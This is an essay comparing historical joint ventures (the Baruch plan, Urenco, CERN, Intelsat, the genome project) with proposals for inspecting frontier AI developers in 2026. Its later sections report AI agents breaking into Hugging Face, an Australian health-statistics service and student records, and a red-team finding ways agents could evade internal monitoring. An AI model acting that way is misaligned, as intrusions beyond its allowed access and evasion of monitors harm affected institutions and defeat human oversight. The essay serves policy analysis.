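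Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

In December the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Moscow, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

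### Who was to blame

Baruch's changes made the plan harder to accept. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, both unknown to the rest of the world, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue the talks. Baruch also spent months fighting over the veto, which mattered little because the other countries could have acted against a country that broke the treaty without the Security Council's permission.

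But the original version also let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage and set no date for American factories to stop making them. Stalin, who had committed himself to building a bomb and disliked foreign inspectors, would probably have refused either version. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

American overconfidence was another obstacle, because officials who expected a long lead saw less reason to give it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

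Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because several problems would each have been enough to make it fail. They stress that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The most general obstacle they identify is that monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, a problem that didn't depend on Stalin's personality.

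Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the failed plan proposed, fits that view. By then, however, the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly for other governments to ask it to surrender.

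### Urenco and the stolen centrifuges

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared uranium enrichment, one of the activities that the 1946 consultants had considered too dangerous for national control. Until then, Western countries had bought most of their enriched uranium from the United States. The three governments announced the principles of a partnership in November 1968, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, and signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty committed them to develop the gas centrifuge together, according to its full title in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO Treaties* (1970). A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving a higher share of the useful lighter ones near the centre.

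Their company, Urenco, sells enrichment to power companies. The British and Dutch governments own a third each and two German utilities share the rest, according to the encyclopedia entry *Urenco Group*. A committee of the three governments supervises security, exports and changes of ownership. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so a government can stop its partners from misusing the technology even without a majority.

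By the end of 2012, Urenco had nearly 30% of the world market for uranium enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Its centrifuges used about a fiftieth of the electricity that the American diffusion plants needed for the same work, and the last of those plants stopped enriching uranium in 2013. The partners had started behind and helped end American dominance with a better method rather than a larger budget. But this took them about forty years, in a market where the product hardly changed.

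The partnership also suffered one of the most damaging thefts of nuclear technology. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent more than two weeks at Almelo helping to translate secret German centrifuge documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, then led the enrichment programme that produced material for Pakistan's bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the first centrifuges Iran installed were based on a design he had stolen.

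Joint ownership probably made this easier, because secret German documents had to be sent to a Dutch site and a subcontractor supplied the translator. A purely national project can leak too, but each partner adds people and companies that the others have not vetted. Urenco and its French counterpart, Areva, have since put the classified know-how in a separate company that they own equally. That company can supply finished centrifuges without teaching the buyer how to make them.

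An AI project would lose more from a similar theft, because stolen model weights are ready to run. Khan needed years of work and a worldwide buying operation to turn drawings into working machines.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because the largest particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them to build alone. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

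Members pay according to their average national income over the latest three years with available figures, and the governing council revises the scale every three years. A country with ten times its neighbour's income therefore pays about ten times as much, unless the council caps its share. Each country still has one vote. Members can opt out of some programmes and may leave with notice.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, credits much of CERN's success to this stable funding. Members don't insist on contracts worth as much as they paid in. Some pay from their foreign affairs budgets, which politicians are less likely to cut, and several closed their own physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. The council can decide by majority but usually reaches consensus, and it leaves most scientific choices to scientists.

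CERN's first large accelerator began work in 1959, several months before a similar American one at Brookhaven, but American physicists made more of the big discoveries of the 1960s. CERN pulled ahead later, partly because Congress cancelled its most ambitious competitor, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. Frazier notes that CERN was planning a similar machine for nearly one-eighth of the cost. CERN could reuse a tunnel it had already dug, so shared ownership explains only part of the saving.

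CERN now has a near-monopoly on particle collisions at the highest energies, but that gives its members no power over anyone else. Physicists from more than 70 countries work there, and outsiders can read the results. According to Belfield, states could invite adversaries into projects such as CERN because the work had no significant military use, which seriously weakens the comparison with AI. Even CERN has found including adversaries difficult, and in November 2024 it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia over the war in Ukraine.

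Frontier AI research also costs far more than CERN. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly CERN's yearly budget on research computing every month. Frazier expects governments to withhold the data, chips and experts that a CERN for AI would need, because they consider AI important for security and economic growth. He prefers an expert panel, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would regularly summarise the research on AI's risks. A panel would be much easier to create, but it would own no models and could not stop anyone from monopolising them.

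### Intelsat

The United States led in satellite communications in the early 1960s and chose to share ownership while it was still ahead. It needed partners, because a satellite link to Paris or Tokyo is useless without a ground station and a telephone company at the other end. In August 1964, the United States and a small group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat under temporary agreements. The first satellite went into orbit in April 1965, and by July 1969 the network covered the world.

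The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. It began with 61% of the ownership and votes, and it managed the system. Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%. Important decisions normally needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. This gave Comsat a veto, and it needed only a few allies to pass a proposal. The European members could block a proposal only if nearly all of them opposed it.

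Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and tied ownership to use. A country that accounted for 3% of the traffic owned about 3% of the system, paid 3% of its capital costs and had about 3% of the votes. No member could have more than 40% of the votes on the board. As other countries' traffic grew, American ownership fell, and an international staff gradually took over management from Comsat.

Intelsat prevented a purely American monopoly by creating a shared one. Members had to consult it before they set up competing international systems. The United States reinforced this rule through its control of rockets. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if the owners did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The Soviet Union stayed outside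 Intelsat and started a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

Governments gradually lost interest in protecting Intelsat, the shared monopoly. The United States decided in 1984 to allow private competitors, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat had unfair legal privileges. An American law passed in 2000 would have restricted Intelsat's business in the United States unless it became a private company, which it did in July 2001. The member states kept a small organisation to make sure that poorer countries still had service.

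Intelsat brought satellite communications to many countries that could not have launched a satellite themselves, which supports Forethought's choice of it as a model for AI. But its members shared a communications service rather than a tool that could help one of them dominate the rest, so American officials could give up votes without worrying that Belgium or Brazil would use the satellites against the United States.

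### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project had no single owner. Laboratories in six countries did the work, and the largest funders were American government agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. The project started in 1990, with completion planned for 2005. From 1996 the laboratories had to put new sequences online within 24 hours, partly to encourage research and partly, some scholars think, to discourage gene patents. A laboratory that held data back could damage its chances of future grants.

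In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the data. The public project responded by bringing its deadline forward to 2003 and promising a draft before then. The Wellcome Trust also greatly increased its funding. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public laboratories finished in April 2003.

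Daily releases put the public laboratories at a disadvantage in the race, because Celera could add their data to its own while they could not freely use Celera's. The policy worked anyway. Nobody could make a sequence private again once it was online, so Celera could charge only for what the public project had not yet reached.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) measured the effect of those charges. Celera had sequenced 1,682 genes, about 6% of those known, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them. Drug companies knew that all the data would be free by 2003, but they reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access because, according to Venter, they did not want to wait.

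By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Public laboratories had sequenced some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes may have been less promising. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended, and genes freed in 2002 with genes freed in 2003. Across these tests, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%. At the end of the study, researchers still knew less about the genes that had stayed restricted for the extra year.

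This does not prove the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition from Celera probably made the public project finish sooner, which brought forward research on every gene, and Williams did not try to measure that benefit. Later work also shows that private rights differ in their effects. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found no important effect on later innovation, possibly because a patent makes the sequence public, whereas Celera's contracts restricted use of the data itself.

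### Which conditions hold for AI

| Case | Did it prevent a monopoly? | Did it keep pace? | Who controlled it? | What made it possible, or was missing | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 atomic plan | No | Never began | Nobody | Missing: a leader and a rival that both felt safe enough to share | Not yet |
| Urenco | Yes, it weakened American dominance | Yes, over decades | Three governments, unanimously | A cheaper method that the partners could develop themselves | Possibly |
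| CERN | There was no dangerous monopoly to prevent | Yes, after a slow start | Member states, guided by scientists | No military use and results that were safe to publish | No |
| Intelsat | It replaced an American monopoly with a shared one | Yes, until competitors arrived | The United States at first | A leader that needed foreign partners | Partly |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes, with more money | American agencies and a British charity | A fixed goal and data that were safe to publish | Mostly no |

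CERN and the genome project succeeded in large part because they published their results openly. This kept members from suspecting one another and made private control pointless. AI developers can also publish safety research and weaker models, but they could not safely publish the weights of the most dangerous models.

The genome was also a finite target. Once the public laboratories had sequenced all of it, Celera had no exclusive data left to sell. A public AI project that matched today's best model would have to match a newer one within months, and its budget would have to grow with its competitors'. Joint projects have usually had more time. Even Urenco, whose treaty was negotiated quickly, needed decades to become a leading supplier.

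Urenco's history gives mid-sized countries some reason to hope that a new method could make up for a smaller budget. But the American diffusion plants could not switch to centrifuges cheaply, whereas a leading AI company could adopt a better algorithm as soon as it learned of it. The partners would therefore have to keep the method secret, and Khan's theft shows how hard that is when several countries and their contractors share the work.

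The condition behind Intelsat comes closest to holding for AI. American AI companies depend on foreign suppliers for their chips, much as Comsat depended on foreign ground stations. This gives allies something to bargain with, although Belfield doubts that East Asian governments could withhold their supplies while they rely on American military protection. Intelsat's smaller members also gained because the first agreement was temporary and required members to start work on a permanent replacement by 1969. Countries that had accepted American control to get the network running therefore had a fixed date on which to ask for more votes.

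## Whether the United States, China and the companies would accept inspection

By early December 2026, the leading American AI companies had agreed to allow some outside inspection, mostly on terms they set themselves. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

### Who sends the inspector

Suppose AI agents break out of an American company's training system and attack a hospital's computers abroad. An evaluator invited by the company could read the logs and publish what happened, but could not stop the training, and the company could end the evaluator's access. A U.S. government examiner could use legal powers to demand the logs and order the company to stop training. The hospital's government would still depend on Washington for information unless it, or an international body it belonged to, could send an inspector.

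People often call all of these "independent oversight", which makes a company's consent to one sound like consent to the others.

| | Who chooses them | Can the company refuse? | Can they stop the work? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen evaluators | The company | Yes | No | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has allowed a shorter test |
| National examiners | A government | Not lawfully | If the law allows it | Partial powers in the EU and some American states; no federal examiner |
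| Foreign or international inspectors | Other states, or a body they set up | Only with its government's protection | Depends on the treaty | None with access to American or Chinese frontier developers under a treaty |

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and, in serious cases, order those models off the European market. The Commission is a foreign examiner to American companies, but its power over them comes from their wish to sell in Europe, so it has much less power over models they keep in-house.

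American states have started with disclosure. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives state bodies a role in verifying it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law. The report also shows how few people can do this work. Since contributing to it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

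### What changed in the summer of 2026

The case for outside inspection became much stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. August (2026) reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew. Anthropic then found intrusions by its own models, and by late September the two companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number is a poor measure of how serious the incidents were, but it suggests that most of what an inspector would want to know about happens during training and testing, before there is a product to examine.

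August, an AI auditor, describes a much smaller case in which a university chatbot meant for general questions about the academic calendar began opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not officially record it because no rule required them to. August wants developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and give auditors access to their testing environments.

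On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also asked for outside help in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it did not commit anyone to using them. Still, OpenAI's employees defeated their own board in 2023 by threatening to leave, so it matters which side they would take in a dispute over inspection. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and it is hard to tell how many would resign.

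### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei responded on 12 September by promising to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they would get desks and access badges, and would see the company's training and safety procedures. Anthropic would have no editorial control over what the evaluators published about risks, incidents and practices.

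The evaluators could also publish what access they "received or didn't receive", which may be the most useful part of the pledge. If a company found a reason to keep them out of a particular meeting or database, they could make the refusal public, though they could not overrule it.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, backed its general direction. Ough is wary of such promises because OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at least begun, and was working with embedded evaluators by November.

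The White House preferred a looser arrangement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
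3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On 4 December the White House promised auditing standards, which would add some detail, but the developers themselves are to write them.

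### What METR found at OpenAI

One outside test gives some idea of what invited inspectors can achieve. OpenAI gave two researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, deep access and three weeks to try to defeat the system it used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. It also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs.

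OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Two people therefore helped expose an important gap in three weeks, and the company closed it without a regulator's order. But METR published the findings on 22 October, and they described the system as it stood on 21 July. A report that arrives three months late can help improve the next system, but it is much less useful for stopping a dangerous run.

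On 9 October, between the test and the report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

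Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and embedded evaluators make secrets harder to protect. But evaluators learn much from staff, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Either way, employees who don't know what they can safely tell an evaluator will probably say less. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides, especially if someone other than the employer decided disputes.

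### From pledges to legislation

By November Amodei had concluded that voluntary steps were not enough. The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds AI, and government control over the pace of development. According to the summary in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

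Anthropic has already taken some of the steps. It pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This goes slightly further than its prospectus, which, according to Mowshowitz, said it would not slow down unless the industry did. The training delay is short, but Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and could have found reasons to skip it.

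Other companies made proposals on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. In July, Hassabis had proposed an American standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that supervises the country's stockbrokers. Companies would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The White House was reportedly reviewing a similar idea.

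The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that companies still decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. It adds that an inspectorate with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. If AI companies paid for the inspectorate, it would also have the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies that were paid by the firms they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

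A test before release could also miss the models that matter most for monopoly. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. If the companies keep those models for their own research, a release test would never apply to them. Amodei's proposed waiting period would still cover them because it limits how a developer may use a model internally.

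### Whether the rules would entrench the leaders

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to keep competitors out. He argued that big developers can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he had made a similar argument in September, when he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

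Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators, audits and reports cost each covered developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.25% of Anthropic's research computing costs, at the rate of early 2026, but 10% of the budget of a challenger that spends $500 million a year on research. Congress could exempt developers below a compute threshold, which would deal with most of Sacks's small custom models. The exemption would not help a challenger about to cross the threshold, which is the kind of company that keeps the leaders from becoming monopolists. A public fund could pay for that company's first inspections.

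Some evidence also suggests that companies give most attention to the rules that suit them. In June OpenAI proposed a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessors. Anthropic's June framework would allow preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strict. According to The Decoder, it would also use a rating and assignment system to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

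But the waiting period would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to protect its lead, because it would interrupt the company's use of its best model to build a better one. If the rule applied only to American companies, a Chinese developer 90 days behind could catch up during a single wait. If it applied to everyone, the leader would stay ahead but could not widen the gap as quickly.

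Sacks's charge also applies to the arrangement he prefers, in which the large companies write the standards and hire their own auditors. Congress could at least take some of those choices away from them by law.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Michael Kratsios quickly added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which is Washington's usual objection. A week after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls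 to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The next exchange was due in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a separate date or said who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

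Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise is worthwhile, but Bessent described no way to check it, and Harack and colleagues expect military uses of AI to be the hardest to verify. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

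None of these agreements lets an inspector from one country into the other. The incident channel doesn't oblige a government to find out what its companies are doing, and it would pass on only the warnings that a government already had and chose to share. It would also leave out other countries that suffer harm. In June, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records.

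### Rome, the United Nations and Shanghai

Other proposals include more countries but give nobody the right to enter a data centre.

| Initiative | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Add moral pressure: the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called for a global slowdown | Bind any government or company |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts assess the evidence and report every year | Demand data from developers or prescribe policy |
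| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments and others together each year to discuss rules | Make binding decisions or send inspectors |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 | Promote cooperation, shared standards and access for developing countries | Inspect frontier developers, under the published proposal |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views and warnings | Check whether a warning is true or complete |

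The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military matters. The panel could help with inspection later, because governments will need a common account of the risks before they can agree on thresholds. But it has to rely on published research and whatever companies choose to share, so it will know least about unreleased models, which are the most important ones.

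China's proposed organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, appeals mainly to countries that want help in using AI. It could win support for Chinese standards without opening any Chinese laboratory to inspection. It is also much easier for a government to agree to discuss oversight at the UN than to hand over a list of its data centres. In September, twenty countries called for a global oversight body. Their proposal comes closer to inspection than anything in the table, but it does not provide the body with staff or powers.

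### Who would gain from inspection

The leading companies have more reason to accept inspectors than they did a year ago. An outside check could reassure customers, slow rivals who cut corners, and help a company show after an accident that it had taken care. But the companies would be much less willing to reveal their training methods to an international team that included Chinese experts. A company that accepts embedded evaluators from friendly organisations may therefore still refuse international inspection.

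The American government would probably see inspection as a poor trade as long as it thinks its lead is secure. Inspection would reveal the size of that lead and perhaps restrict what the United States may do, in return for information about a weaker rival. Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If officials believe that, they will see little need to bargain, just as their predecessors saw little need in 1946. They might change their minds if a Chinese model matched the American ones, or if there were an accident they could not explain.

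China's incentives are mixed too. Inspectors at American companies would tell Beijing a lot about the leading developers and could give early warning of an attempt at dominance. But inspectors in China might find smuggled chips or military work. Beijing would also have little reason to accept limits that kept it in second place, and Amodei's plan asks Washington to seek cooperation while keeping its export controls. The nuclear treaty offered technology in return for inspection. A similar offer of chips might work less well, because China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while it develops its own.

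Small states have the most to gain from inspection, since most of them have no frontier developer to open to inspectors and no other way to check the leaders. They would struggle to get others to agree, but they can offer sites for data centres, and those that supply the chip industry have more to bargain with. Large markets can make access for inspection a condition of sale, as the EU has begun to do. America's allies may refuse to recognise an American inspectorate as their own. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body that American industry pays for.

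### Decisions to watch in 2027

The first deadline is the end of January, when American developers are due to finish their oversight standards. The standards would be a real advance if they prevented a developer from dismissing its auditor for an unwelcome report, and let the auditor examine internal models and publish the results. If each company chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor may see, little will have changed since the METR test.

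- Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a bill based on Amodei's outline may get a hearing. The parts to look for are a legal right to enter, a power to stop training, and coverage of models that never go on sale. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.
- Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the talks survive, the two governments could agree on a written definition of an incident, or let their engineers test verification equipment together. A joint test would be a much stronger sign than another dialogue.
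- The UN's Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments that want an inspectorate could pay for a pilot there and volunteer their own data centres, without waiting for Washington.
- The European Commission could use its new powers to examine a leading American model. The company's response, and Washington's, would show whether foreign examination is tolerable when a large market depends on it.

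Evidence of whether companies would accept inspection may come from Anthropic's evaluators sooner than from any government. The evaluators will probably find something eventually that the company would prefer not to have published. If they publish it and keep their access, other companies will find it harder to argue that such access is unworkable.
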